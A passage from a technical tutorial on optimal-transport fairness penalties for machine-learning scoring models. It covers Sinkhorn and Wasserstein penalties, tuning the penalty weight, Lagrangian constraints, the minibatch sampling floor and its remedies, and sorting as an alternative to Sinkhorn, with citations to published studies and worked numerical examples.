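if sA and sB both contain someone:
    C[i,j]  = |sA[i] − sB[j]|
    CA[i,k] = |sA[i] − sA[k]|;  CB[j,l] = |sB[j] − sB[l]|
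    with gradient recording off:
        P,  v  = sinkhorn(C,  ε)        # plan and OT_ε
        QA, vA = sinkhorn(CA, ε)
        QB, vB = sinkhorn(CB, ε)
        value  = v − vA/2 − vB/2        # S_ε
    carrier = sum(P·C) − sum(QA·CA)/2 − sum(QB·CB)/2
    penalty = value + carrier − constant(carrier)
    loss    = loss + λ·penalty

θ = θ − η · gradient(loss, θ)
```

The function `constant` returns a number with no gradient. In the definition of `penalty`, the two copies of `carrier` cancel in value, so the logged value is S_ε. The first copy still has a gradient, which equals the gradient of S_ε by the envelope theorem. A real program would also compute the log loss directly from the logits, because the sigmoid can underflow before its logarithm is taken.

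### What the penalty compares

The pseudocode compares probabilities, which gives every cut-off equal weight and suits most projects. If the program first passes the scores through an increasing function φ, the distance becomes the integral of gap(τ)·φ′(τ), so φ′(τ) is the weight on cut-off τ. For logits, φ′(τ) is 1/(τ(1 − τ)), which is 4 at a cut-off of 0.5 and about 100 at 0.99. A penalty on logits therefore concentrates on people with near-certain predictions, and a few extreme logits can dominate it. However, its gradient does not fade near 0 and 1, which matters to a fraud team that acts only on scores above 0.99. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) penalise sigmoid outputs and note that penalties on the margin, the distance to the decision boundary, have been criticised as ineffective. A lender whose cut-offs all lie between 0.8 and 0.95 can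 choose a φ that is steep there and almost flat elsewhere.

A developer can also penalise a hidden layer, as Oneto and colleagues did. If the hidden vectors have the same distribution in both groups, then so does anything that later layers compute from them, and one network body can serve several tasks. Sorting doesn't work on vectors, so this penalty needs Sinkhorn's algorithm. However, the scores can still differ between groups when the distance between hidden vectors is small, because if the later layers stretch distances by up to a factor of L, W1 between the scores can be up to L times W1 between the hidden vectors. Lohaus and colleagues also say that methods of this kind typically lose more accuracy, because they try to make every later classifier fair instead of one. A developer who will deploy a single score should penalise that score.

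To target equalised odds instead of demographic parity, the program splits the batch by outcome as well as by group. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, a model for credit risk, write the three options as

- independence: W1 between the two groups' scores
- equalised odds: W1 between the groups among people with Y = 0, plus W1 among people with Y = 1
- equal opportunity: W1 among people with one outcome only, in their case those who did not default.

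Zhao and colleagues use the first two as measures of a finished model. The penalty uses outcomes only during training, so the deployed model works as before. The equalised-odds sum gives both outcomes the same weight even if only 5% of borrowers default. This keeps defaulters from being ignored, but each batch contains few of them, so their distance is the noisier of the two.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with six features, raised the first feature by one standard deviation in one group, and trained a logistic regression with the equalised-odds penalty. As λ grew, the coefficient on the first feature shrank towards zero, while the other coefficients changed relatively little. In effect, the penalty removed the feature that carried most of the group difference, along with any information it gave about individuals.

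### More than two groups

The penalty can compare every pair of groups or each group with a common target. With eight groups, comparing every pair requires solving 36 transport problems per step, 28 for the pairs and eight for the self terms. Comparing each group with a fixed target requires 16, eight for the comparisons and eight for the groups' self terms, since the target's self term is constant.

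Jiang and colleagues use the Wasserstein barycentre as the target, which is the distribution with the smallest total distance to the groups, weighted by group size. By the triangle inequality, the threshold gaps summed over all ordered pairs of the K groups are at most 2(K − 1) times the sum of the groups' distances to the barycentre, so reducing those distances lowers the upper bound on the gaps. In their experiments, they computed the barycentre only once, from the scores of an unpenalised model.

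If the target is the W1 barycentre, its score at each rank is the weighted median of the groups' scores at that rank. With two groups of unequal size, the weighted median is always the larger group's score, so the penalty moves only the smaller group's scores. The barycentre for squared distances uses the weighted mean at each rank, which lies between the two groups' scores. A developer who wants both groups to move can use that barycentre or penalise the distance between pairs of groups.

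A sum of distances can also hide one group whose scores are far from the rest. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) instead limits the largest distance between any two groups. If every group's distribution is within half that limit of a common target, then by the triangle inequality every pair is within the limit. A simpler way to use this idea in a training loop is to penalise the sum but record the largest pairwise distance.

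### Whether the model sees the sensitive attribute

Computing the penalty requires each person's group label during training, but the model does not need the label as an input. Jiang and colleagues trained models with and without it as an input. The models without it suit organisations that are not allowed to use the label, or do not have it, when they make decisions.

A network can still infer the protected attribute when it is not given as an input. Lohaus and colleagues trained image classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' mean scores. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last layer. They did this for 72 pairs of target and protected attributes, with twelve values of λ per pair. In 71 pairs, the protected attribute tended to become easier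 to predict as λ rose. Accuracy reached 98% for gender. On some tasks, they could closely reproduce the penalised network's decisions by adding a multiple of a gender prediction to an ordinary score. They conclude that such networks treat people differently by group, which they think US law would often prohibit. For instance, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

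Their experiments used a penalty on means, but theory suggests that the same happens with a transport penalty. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) derive the best predictor under squared loss with a squared 2-Wasserstein penalty when the attribute is unavailable at prediction time. This predictor shifts each person's score in proportion to how strongly their features indicate one group over the other. If someone's features are typical of women, their score shifts almost as a known woman's would, even if they are not a woman. Omitting the attribute therefore does not stop the model from inferring it from other features, and a developer who omits it for legal reasons should also ask a lawyer about such inference.

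Where the law permits the group attribute as an input, including it makes the gap easier to close, because the network can then shift a whole group's scores without distorting features that also distinguish people within the group.

### A distance or a squared distance

W1 and squared distances leave different people with the remaining gap, and under squared loss the difference has an exact form. Wang and colleagues study two groups with shares r₁ and r₂ of the population and a predictor that knows the group. They compare the groups rank by rank. At a given rank, let d* be the gap between the two groups' scores in the best unpenalised model and d the gap after adjustment. The extra squared loss at that rank is

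(change in the weighted average of the two scores)² + r₁r₂(d* − d)²

This is the rule that the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, applied to the two groups' changes. Moving the weighted average adds loss without changing the gap, so the best adjustment keeps that average fixed. Only the variance term has to be traded off against fairness.

If the developer sets a limit on W1, the best adjustment is soft-thresholding, which subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank and sets gaps smaller than that amount to zero. If the limit is on the 2-Wasserstein distance, the best adjustment multiplies all gaps by the same factor. If the limit is on the largest gap, the best adjustment reduces any gap above the limit to the limit and leaves the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that all three adjustments preserve the ranking within each group.

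The penalty version follows from the same expression. With a W1 penalty, each rank contributes

r₁r₂(d* − d)² + λ|d|

For a positive gap, setting the derivative to zero gives d = d* − λ/(2r₁r₂), and if this is negative the minimum is at d = 0. For equal groups r₁r₂ is ¼, so the penalty subtracts 2λ from every gap. With a squared 2-Wasserstein penalty, λd² replaces λ|d|, and the solution is d = d*/(1 + λ/(r₁r₂)), or d*/(1 + 4λ) for equal groups. The formula of Generali Lince and colleagues reduces to the same factor. At λ = 0.05:

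| Gap before | After W1 penalty | After squared 2-Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.333 |

The same λ reduces the gaps by different amounts in the two columns, so a better comparison holds the final W1 fixed. If each gap applies to a third of the ranks, the W1 penalty brings the average gap from 0.217 to 0.133. The squared penalty needs λ = 0.156 to match that average, and it leaves gaps of 0.031, 0.123 and 0.246. The W1 penalty adds less loss (0.0019 against 0.0025) and gives a third of the ranks exact parity, but it leaves a wider gap for the people who started with the widest one. Generali Lince and colleagues connect choices of this kind to a dispute in ethics. They call the squared penalty egalitarian because it moves everyone a little, and they contrast it with a total variation penalty, which closes some gaps completely and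 leaves the rest untouched. The W1 penalty falls between the two.

If 90% of the people belong to one group, r₁r₂ is only 0.09 and λ = 0.05 subtracts 0.278 from every gap, compared with 0.1 when the groups are the same size. A penalty weight tuned on balanced data is thus nearly three times as strong on this data. The weighted average stays fixed, so the smaller group covers 90% of the distance, since changing the scores of few people adds little to the average loss.

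With log loss, moving a score s adds roughly the squared change divided by 2s(1 − s) to the loss. For equal groups, a W1 penalty then reduces the gap by about 4λ·s(1 − s), which is λ for scores near 0.5 and 0.36λ for scores near 0.1. So a penalty on probabilities closes gaps in the middle of the range first. The Sinkhorn divergence behaves like a squared distance for gaps below ε, so it shrinks small gaps without closing them completely. For densely packed scores with a uniform gap of 0.05, squared loss and λ = 0.05, a penalty with ε = 0.01 leaves a gap of about 0.01, where W1 would leave none.

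Squared penalties help during training because their gradient shrinks smoothly as the groups' score distributions converge. Le's convergence theorem also applies to the squared transport cost, and Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) prove in *Metrizing Fairness* that two squared distances, including squared MMD, give unbiased gradients from small batches. The squared penalty is also fairer when people near the extremes of the gap have the most to lose. W1 is preferable when the audit metric is the average threshold gap.

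### Tuning λ

The soft-thresholding result gives a starting value for λ. With log loss and balanced groups, a λ of about the size of the unpenalised model's W1 should close a good part of the gap. A network that does not see the attribute will usually need a larger λ. Published ranges are wide. Medina-Olivares and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 4, and Jiang and colleagues tried nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. A reasonable first sweep includes λ = 0 and six or seven positive values spaced by factors of about three, with several random seeds for each value.

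Each run should begin with a warm-up. A new network gives almost everyone the same score, so the penalty is near zero and its gradient is mostly noise. A large λ at this stage can keep the scores from spreading out. Jiang and colleagues avoided these problems by starting from the parameters of a trained, unpenalised logistic regression. In a deep network, the equivalent is to train on the prediction loss alone until the validation loss flattens and then raise λ to its full value over a few epochs.

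Deciding when to stop training is harder. Jiang and colleagues suggest early stopping as a second way to control the trade-off, since error often rises as the groups converge and stopping partway gives a point in between. This saves training runs, but it makes the result depend on the step size and on when training stops. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found in *FFB*, a benchmark of 45,079 training runs with several fairness methods, that on tabular and image data the fairness measures fluctuated much more between runs than accuracy did. A developer who keeps the epoch with the smallest gap will therefore often be keeping a chance fluctuation. Han, Chi and colleagues got stable fairness measures by cutting the learning rate tenfold every 50 steps and stopping once it fell below 0.00001. The benchmark did not include a Wasserstein penalty, but the same reasoning applies, so it is safer to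 let each run settle.

Each run in the sweep gives a point to plot, with validation loss on one axis and W1 on the other. W1 should be the exact value, computed by sorting the scores from the whole validation set. The plot should show individual seeds, since a difference between two values of λ means little if their results overlap across seeds.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues add a reference curve to such a plot. They use an unpenalised model to estimate the risk for each person in the validation set. They then optimise the scores directly, without a network, minimising expected log loss plus a multiple of the distance between the groups. Repeating this for many multiples traces the best trade-off they can find for those people. If a trained model lies far from the curve, part of its loss comes from the architecture or the optimiser, and tuning λ won't remove that part. However, the optimisation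 uses everyone's group and outcome, so a network given neither can't be expected to reach the curve.

Within-group unfairness is a third quantity to report next to the plot. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) swept λ for a penalty based on the earth mover's distance, another name for W1, and trained each model five times per value. On every dataset, unfairness among members of the same group rose as the gap between groups fell. The paper suggests that in one dataset the features barely distinguished the groups, so the model had to make extreme changes to its scores. A simple check is to count the pairs of people within each group whose order changes relative to the unpenalised model.

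To choose λ, the developer should set the largest acceptable W1 before looking at the results, then take the smallest λ that keeps W1 below that limit across seeds on validation data. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) uses a rule of this form for its penalty baselines. Taking the run with the lowest W1, as Jiang and colleagues did, is reasonable when comparing methods on fairness, but it ignores accuracy when choosing a model to deploy. The final check needs data that was not used to make the choice.

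### Why a penalty sets no limit

The loss sets a trade-off but does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) draw this distinction in *Position*. They object partly on grounds of accountability, because a team can relax a fairness requirement by lowering λ and the change looks like ordinary tuning.

They also show that some levels may be out of reach for every λ. Their example minimises cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, with the requirement that sin(x) be at most some limit below 1. The constrained solution is the point where sin(x) equals the limit. The penalised objective, cos(x) + λ sin(x), is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval and never in between. For λ below 1 the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the limit, and for λ above 1 it is at x = 0, where sin(x) is zero but cos(x) is largest. In a sweep, this appears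 as a jump from almost no effect to total collapse between two neighbouring values of λ. It can happen only where the trade-off curve is not convex, which does not occur in convex problems but may in neural networks.

In a classification experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The first 14 left the average at 54% or below, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a suitable weight.

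Their alternative is a Lagrangian method, in which the weight changes during training. For a limit c on the distance, the program adds one line after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ · (distance − c))

The weight rises while the distance exceeds the limit and falls once the distance is within it. In the same experiment, 15 of the 20 values of η_λ reached the 70% target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that satisfied the requirement. Each run took about 5% longer.

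With this method, the weight λ can oscillate, and noisy batch estimates disturb it. W1 between two small samples is above zero even when the groups are identical, so λ would grow without end if the limit were below that noise level. Jiang and colleagues had a related problem with a constrained baseline, which produced degenerate classifiers without a slack of 0.05 on its constraints. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) observe in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that no constrained method has yet become standard for deep networks. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new people.

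The fairness layers of Troxell and colleagues go further and build the limit into the network. The last layer replaces a batch's raw outputs with the closest outputs, in squared distance, whose group means differ by no more than the limit. Suppose two groups, A and B, make up the whole batch. If the gap in means exceeds the limit by R, the layer shifts all of A's outputs by one constant and all of B's by a constant in the opposite direction. The sizes of the two shifts add up to R, and the smaller group moves further. Backpropagation through the layer removes the part of the gradient that would widen the gap, so the rest of the network learns with the correction in place.

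The guarantee holds for the means but not for the threshold gaps. The layer also needs each person's group at prediction time, and each person's output depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues relax the limit on each batch and prove that the average gap over many batches, weighted by batch size, ends up within the original limit.

Their experiments show that a penalty controls the result only loosely. In a wage model with ten fairness requirements, penalty weights of 0.01 and 1 each satisfied one requirement, a weight of 10 satisfied nine, and a weight of 100 satisfied all ten. On image tasks with very tight limits, the penalised networks did no better than guessing. But these experiments penalised means, and limits as tight as 0.0001 suit a projection much better than a penalty, so the results are weak evidence about a Sinkhorn penalty with a modest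 target.

A hard limit on W1 itself is possible when the group is known at prediction time. The soft-thresholding formula of Wang and colleagues can adjust a finished model's scores until W1 on a calibration sample equals the limit, though the match is only approximate on other data. A penalty is adequate when the organisation wants smaller gaps but has no fixed threshold to meet. When a regulator or contract sets a threshold, a constraint or a calibrated adjustment is better, followed by a test on new data.

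### When training goes wrong

Three faults account for much of the trouble with a badly set loop, and each has a check that takes a few minutes.

| Symptom | First check | Next suspects |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty stays flat | The size of the penalty's gradient on the scores | λ too small; ε too large; scores stuck near 0 or 1 |
| The loss diverges or becomes NaN | Whether a batch had an empty group, or the solver ran outside the log domain | Step size too large for this λ |
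| Scores bunch together | Whether the code subtracts both self terms | λ too large |

If the penalty stays flat during training and its gradient is exactly zero, the program has usually cut the scores off from the network, for example by computing the cost matrix while gradient recording was off. If the gradient is not zero, the next check is its size relative to the prediction loss's gradient. A penalty gradient one-thousandth as large explains a flat curve without any bug.

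If scores bunch together, the model should be compared with one that gives everybody the same score, which has a W1 of zero and so looks perfectly fair by that measure. Lohaus and colleagues saw networks collapse in this way at large λ, and discarded any that kept less than a quarter of the unpenalised network's accuracy gain over a constant prediction. The same rule can flag collapsed networks automatically during a sweep.

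## Small batches and small groups

During training, the penalty compares two small samples of scores, and the distance between the samples is on average larger than the distance between the groups. Even if both groups' scores follow the same distribution, sixteen people from one group will not have the same scores as sixteen from the other, so W1 between the two samples is above zero. The average distance between two such samples is the sampling floor.

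Rychener and colleagues prove that, for W1 and a family of related distances, the average penalty on a sample is at least as large as the penalty on the population. At parity it is strictly larger unless everyone has the same score. With W1, this happens because of the absolute value. At any cut-off, chance makes the sample's signed gap sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors cancel on average. Taking the absolute value before averaging makes the negative gaps positive, so the errors no longer cancel.

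### The size of the floor

If scores are uniform on [0, 1], the share of n people who score at or below τ has mean τ and variance τ(1 − τ)/n. The difference between the shares in two independent samples of n and m people has mean zero and variance τ(1 − τ)(1/n + 1/m). Unless the samples are tiny, this difference is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. W1 is the integral of the absolute difference over τ, so

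floor ≈ √(2/π) · √(1/n + 1/m) · ∫ √(τ(1 − τ)) dτ

The integral is the area of a half-disc of radius ½, which is π/8. Multiplying the constants gives

floor ≈ 0.313 · √(1/n + 1/m)

| People in the batch | Floor for W1 |
|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 0.111 |
| 64 and 64 | 0.055 |
| 115 and 13 | 0.092 |

*Random Euclidean matching problems in one dimension* (Caracciolo, D'Achille and Sicuro, 2017) gives a formula from statistical physics for the average cost of matching two random sets of n points, where the cost is the distance raised to a power p above 1. Setting p = 1 in the formula gives 0.443/√n, which equals the floor for equal groups. The next correction, a factor of 1 − 3/(8n), lowers the figure at n = 16 from 0.111 to 0.108.

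The smaller group largely determines the floor. A batch of 128 with 13 people from the smaller group has the same floor as a batch with about 23 people from each group. Even with unlimited people from the larger group, the first batch's floor would fall only from 0.092 to 0.087.

Sampling error inflates small distances far more than large ones. Suppose group B leads by the same margin at every cut-off. With 64 people per group, the batch overstates a true W1 of 0.2 by less than 0.001 on average, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a gap that large. With 16 per group, a true W1 of 0.05 produces an average of 0.119, barely above the average of 0.111 when the two distributions are identical. The batch penalty is therefore least informative near the end of training, when the groups are close.

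### Why averaging over batches does not help

Like the entropic bias, the floor depends on the spread of the scores, so a model at parity can lower its average batch penalty by compressing the scores in both groups. Halving the spread in both groups halves the floor, even with exact W1.

When both groups' scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the population gradient is zero, but gradient descent on batches pushes scores towards 0.5 on average. With n people per group, the average W1 gradient on a person with score s is the person's weight times (2s − 1), times the probability that two samples of n − 1 people contain equal numbers scoring below s. With 16 people per group and a score of 0.9, this probability is 0.25, so the average gradient is 0.8 · 0.25 = 20% of the full W1 gradient. With 64 per group, it is just under 10%.

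Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein*, define a batch loss as the average distance over all possible pairs of batches of a given size. They prove that this loss is at least the true distance and stays positive when the two distributions are equal. For the entropic cost and the Sinkhorn divergence, they also prove that the gradient from a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the batch loss. Stochastic gradient descent therefore optimises the batch loss rather than the distance between the populations. With the batch size fixed, their bound on the error in estimating the batch loss shrinks as the numbers of people and batches grow. Averaging more batches of 16 therefore estimates the batch loss more precisely but does not remove the gap between that loss and the population distance.

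In the running example, if each batch contains one person from each group, the batch loss averages 0.35, the mean of the four pairwise distances, while W1 is 0.25. The entropic cost tends to the same value when ε is very large, and in both cases the gradient on A's score of 0.6 vanishes. Fatras and colleagues describe the batch loss as an interpolation between exact transport, when the batch is the whole dataset, and the average pairwise distance, when it holds one point from each side. When they transferred colours between two photographs of about 940,000 pixels each, very small batches reduced the diversity of colours, as strong entropic regularisation would, while batches of 1,000 preserved it well.

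*Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (Fatras, Zine and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same group, states that the final solution of training is a shrunk version of the target distribution. Le's large-sample theorem does not remove this problem, because it concerns a single growing sample and not a stream of small ones.

### What entropy and the Sinkhorn divergence change

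The self terms in S_ε do not remove the sampling floor. Each one compares a sample with itself, where the true distance is zero, so it cancels only the bias from the entropy term. Removing the floor would require comparing two independent samples from the same group. Fatras and colleagues remark that the Sinkhorn divergence came into use to correct one bias, and that computing it on batches introduced another.

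Smoothing lowers the floor. For densely packed scores, S_ε is roughly the average squared gap divided by 4ε when the differences are well below ε. Between samples of n and m uniform scores, the average squared gap is (1/n + 1/m)/6, or 0.0052 with 64 people per group. At ε = 0.1 this puts the floor of S_ε at about 0.013, against 0.055 for W1. The true floor of S_ε is slightly higher, because differences on a scale finer than ε count for up to twice as much. However, smoothing also shrinks the signal. If B leads by 0.05 at every cut-off, S_ε rises by only about 0.006. At a smaller ε the floor moves back towards that of W1.

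Genevay and colleagues bound the sampling error of the entropic cost in d dimensions by a constant times

(e^(κ/ε)/√n) · (1 + 1/ε^⌊d/2⌋)

where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down and κ depends on the cost and the range of the data. Scores have d = 1, so the exponent of ε in the second factor is zero and that factor is a constant. The exponential remains. For scores in [0, 1] with cost |s − t|, κ is 3, so at ε = 0.1 the bound contains e³⁰, about 10¹³, and puts no useful limit on the error of a real batch. The theorem also assumes a smooth cost, which |s − t| is not. In simulations with a cost based on absolute differences, Genevay and colleagues found behaviour similar to the smooth case, though with a stronger influence of ε.

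*Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) gives a sharper bound for squared distances. The bound has no exponential factor, and in one dimension the error is at most a constant divided by √n, whatever the value of ε. But the floor of exact W1 on scores already falls at this rate, so entropic regularisation does not improve the rate.

### Penalties whose batch gradients are unbiased

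No correction can make a batch estimate of W1 exactly unbiased. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, and let p and q be the shares of ones in the two groups, so that W1 = |p − q|. The expected value of any quantity computed from a fixed number of people is a polynomial in p and q, but neither |p − q| nor its derivative, the sign of p − q, is a polynomial. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) identifies the lack of unbiased sample gradients as a weakness of the Wasserstein distance and proposes the Cramér distance instead. For scores, this is the average squared gap between the groups' cumulative distributions, ∫(F_A − F_B)² dτ, which is half the energy distance.

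Squaring helps because it turns the bias into a separate term that the program can remove. The average of (true gap + sampling error)² is the true gap squared plus the variance of the error. To remove the variance, expand the square into F_A² − 2F_A F_B + F_B². The term F_A(τ)² is the probability that two different people from A both score at or below τ. A naive estimate also pairs each person with themselves, which counts F_A(τ) in place of F_A(τ)². Leaving out these self-pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the average squared gap:

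(1/nm) Σᵢⱼ |sᵢ − tⱼ| − (1/(2n(n − 1))) Σᵢₖ |sᵢ − sₖ| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σⱼₗ |tⱼ − tₗ|

The distance from a person to themselves is zero, so the formula differs from the naive one only in that n(n − 1) and m(m − 1) replace n² and m². If the four people of the running example are a batch from larger groups, the naive estimate is still 0.125, and the unbiased one is 0.35 − 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.10. The unbiased estimate is right on average, but a single batch can give a negative value even though the true quantity is never negative.

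Rychener and colleagues build a complete training method on this idea, for the energy distance and for any squared MMD. The formula divides by n − 1, so each batch needs at least two people from each group, but a random batch of fixed size may contain fewer. Their procedure for a stream of people follows.

1. Draw people until the batch reaches its target size, say 128.
2. If one group has fewer than two people, keep drawing until it has exactly two.
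3. Compute the unbiased penalty from the scores of everyone in the batch.
4. Compute the prediction loss with corrected weights, and take the gradient of the sum.

Step 4 corrects a bias that step 2 introduces. An extended batch always ends with a member of the scarce group, so that group is over-represented on average and the plain mean of the losses is biased. If the batch reached its target size without extension, every person keeps the normal weight of 1/N, where N is the batch size. In an extended batch, each of the two scarce people gets a weight of 1/(2(N − 1)) and everyone else gets 1/(N − 1). The two scarce people therefore count as one person. For a batch that grew to 150, the weights are 1/298 and 1/149. Rychener and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased, and therefore that the gradient of the whole objective is too, provided that the gradients are bounded on average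 by a finite quantity.

Batches need the extension more often when the smaller group makes up less of the population. With a target batch size of 128, about 63% of batches need it if the group's share is 1%, about 1% of batches if it is 5%, and almost none if it is 10%.

For a fixed dataset, a simpler version draws a set number of people from each group for every batch, in proportion to the group's size, so no batch needs extending. The gradient is then unbiased for the penalty on the training set. That penalty also has a sampling floor, but a much lower one than the penalty on a batch.

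### What the experiments found

Two of the experiments by Rychener and colleagues compare the unbiased gradient with the ordinary, biased one, using the energy distance. In the first, a small network predicted a synthetic outcome whose formula changed every 2,000 people. With the biased gradient and a target batch of 4, the network stopped improving after about 500 people, at a high error, but with a batch of 50 it was still improving after 4,000. The unbiased gradient worked best with the small batch, because the network could update often without settling on a poor solution.

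The second used a drug consumption survey, with 1,413 people for training and 472 for testing. The network predicted heroin use, and race was the sensitive attribute. Without a penalty, accuracy was at least 80% and the largest threshold gap was about 20 percentage points. The biased penalty reduced the gap, but results varied strongly with batch size. With the unbiased penalty, results were nearly the same for every batch size.

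They also compared their method on fixed datasets with a Sinkhorn-divergence penalty based on the method of Oneto and colleagues, with ε = 0.1 and each gradient computed from the full training set. They used both methods to train networks with one hidden layer of 16 units at 25 penalty weights, with ten repetitions. The score in the table is the area under the curve of accuracy against the largest threshold gap, where 1 is perfect.

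| Dataset | Sinkhorn, full data | Time | Unbiased energy distance, batches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.825 | 416 s | 0.823 | 7 s |
| Communities and Crime | 0.829 | 217 s | 0.829 | 8 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.666 | 2,299 s | 0.661 | 10 s |
| Adult (income) | out of memory | – | 0.842 | 150 s |

The trade-offs are almost identical, but the Sinkhorn version took between 26 and 230 times as long to run. In the same comparison for equal opportunity, which compares only people with a positive outcome, the Sinkhorn version scored 0.823 against 0.815 on Drug and 0.666 against 0.660 on COMPAS, and the two were again level on Communities and Crime. On regression tasks, the paper's method also did better than an older convex approach, scoring 0.541 against 0.503 on Communities and Crime.

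These experiments do not measure how much the sampling floor harms a Sinkhorn penalty computed on batches, because the Sinkhorn baseline never used batches. They suggest that the divergence itself is a good penalty and that the obstacle is the computation it requires on the full data. Using batches reduces that computation but introduces the bias, and the sensitivity to batch size in the drug experiment suggests that this bias can be harmful.

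### Remedies when a group is scarce

Suppose the smaller group makes up 10% of the training data and the batch size is 128. Drawing exactly 13 people from it and 115 from the other group for each batch prevents empty or nearly empty groups, but the floor stays at 0.092. Drawing 64 from each lowers it to 0.055. The prediction loss then needs reweighting to 0.1 times the smaller group's mean loss plus 0.9 times the larger group's, or the model will be trained as if the groups were equally common. The larger group's loss also becomes noisier, and each person in the smaller group appears nine times as often as a person in the larger one, which makes overfitting more likely. Rychener and colleagues tested batches with fixed proportional counts, but not batches with equal counts.

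A developer can also compute the penalty on more people than are used for the prediction loss. With 1,024 people, 102 of them from the smaller group, the floor is 0.033. Halving the floor takes four times as many people, and the Sinkhorn tables then have sixteen times as many cells. To keep the network within memory, the program can compute all the scores without recording gradients, find the penalty's gradient with respect to each score, and backpropagate in small portions, which requires a second forward pass. The closest test of a larger penalty batch is the equal-opportunity experiment, where Rychener and colleagues raised the whole batch to 512 on the two smallest datasets so that each group had enough people with positive outcomes.

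Storing past scores takes fewer computing resources than enlarging the batch. If the program keeps the scores from the last nine batches, for example, it compares 130 people with 1,150, which gives a floor of 0.029. Only the current batch's scores carry gradients. Each person in that batch has a tenth of their previous weight in the group, so λ must be ten times larger for the penalty to exert the same force. The stored scores come from older versions of the model, and if scores drift by more than the remaining gap during those nine steps, the penalty pushes towards an outdated target. A low learning rate reduces this risk. Neither Fatras and colleagues nor Rychener and colleagues tried this method, so a developer should compare it with a run on larger batches before relying on it.

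The last option is to subtract an estimate of the floor. Subtracting a fixed number, such as 0.092, corrects the value in the training log and stops a Lagrangian weight from growing indefinitely, but it leaves the gradient unchanged. An estimate can remove the squeeze only if it depends on the current scores. Fatras and colleagues use such an estimate, subtracting half the distance between two independent batches drawn from A and half the corresponding distance for B.

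In general this corrected loss can be negative. They found negative values for 2-Wasserstein distances between points on a circle, but none for W1, and left open whether any exist. For W1 between scores, the loss cannot be negative. At each cut-off, the sample shares in A and B are random, and the corrected loss is half the energy distance between their distributions, which is never negative. With batches of equal size, the loss is zero at every cut-off only when the groups' score distributions are equal. With 13 and 115 people the cancellation is incomplete, and a floor of about 0.010 remains.

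The correction requires two batches from each group and two more transport problems per step, and the corrected loss can still be negative on a single batch. Fatras and colleagues report that it performed better than the uncorrected batch loss in their experiments, which did not include a fairness penalty.

| Remedy | People compared | Floor for W1 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional batches | 13 and 115 | 0.092 | almost none |
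| Equal batches | 64 and 64 | 0.055 | reweighted loss, repeated people |
| Larger penalty batch | 102 and 922 | 0.033 | extra passes, larger tables |
| Memory of nine batches | 130 and 1,150 | 0.029 | outdated scores |
| Independent self terms | 13 and 115, each drawn twice | 0.010 | twice the people, two more transport problems |

Equal batches are the natural first step because they need only a change in sampling and a reweighted loss. If the target for W1 is below about 0.05, a larger penalty batch is the safest addition because it changes nothing else in the method. Independent self terms are useful when scores visibly bunch together even though the code correctly subtracts the entropic self terms.

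None of these remedies adds information about people who are not in the data. If the smaller group has 100 people in a training set of 10,000, the W1 floor is 0.031 even when every step uses the whole set. A model can reach a lower W1 on the training data only by fitting chance features of those 100 people, and that gain will not carry over to new members of the group.

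## Sinkhorn against sorting, kernel and other penalties

Sinkhorn iterations work with any cost matrix, but scores are single numbers, so sorting gives the exact transport plan with far less work. Sorting two groups of 10,000 people takes about 270,000 comparisons, while one Sinkhorn sweep processes 200 million table cells and the table takes up 400 MB. Graphics processors run the sweeps in parallel, so the difference in running time is smaller than the difference in operation counts, and in a batch of 128 people both methods take negligible time compared with the network. For large groups, however, a developer who penalises scores needs a good reason to choose Sinkhorn.

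### Sorting groups of different sizes

With equal groups, W1 is the average distance between scores of the same rank. Le gives a compact formula for n people in group A and m in group B. Mark every multiple of 1/n and every multiple of 1/m on the interval from 0 to 1, and call the marks in increasing order h₀ = 0, h₁, …, hₙ₊ₘ = 1 (some may coincide). Then

W1 = Σᵢ | s₍⌈n·hᵢ⌉₎ − t₍⌈m·hᵢ⌉₎ | · (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)

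where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up to a whole number, and s₍ₖ₎ and t₍ₖ₎ are the k-th smallest scores. Between two neighbouring marks, all the mass comes from one person in A and goes to one person in B, so each term is a mass times a distance. Raising the distances to a power q gives the other Wasserstein costs.

Suppose group B of the running example gains a third person, with a score of 0.7. The marks are then 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.

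| Interval | Width | Score in A | Score in B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.067 |
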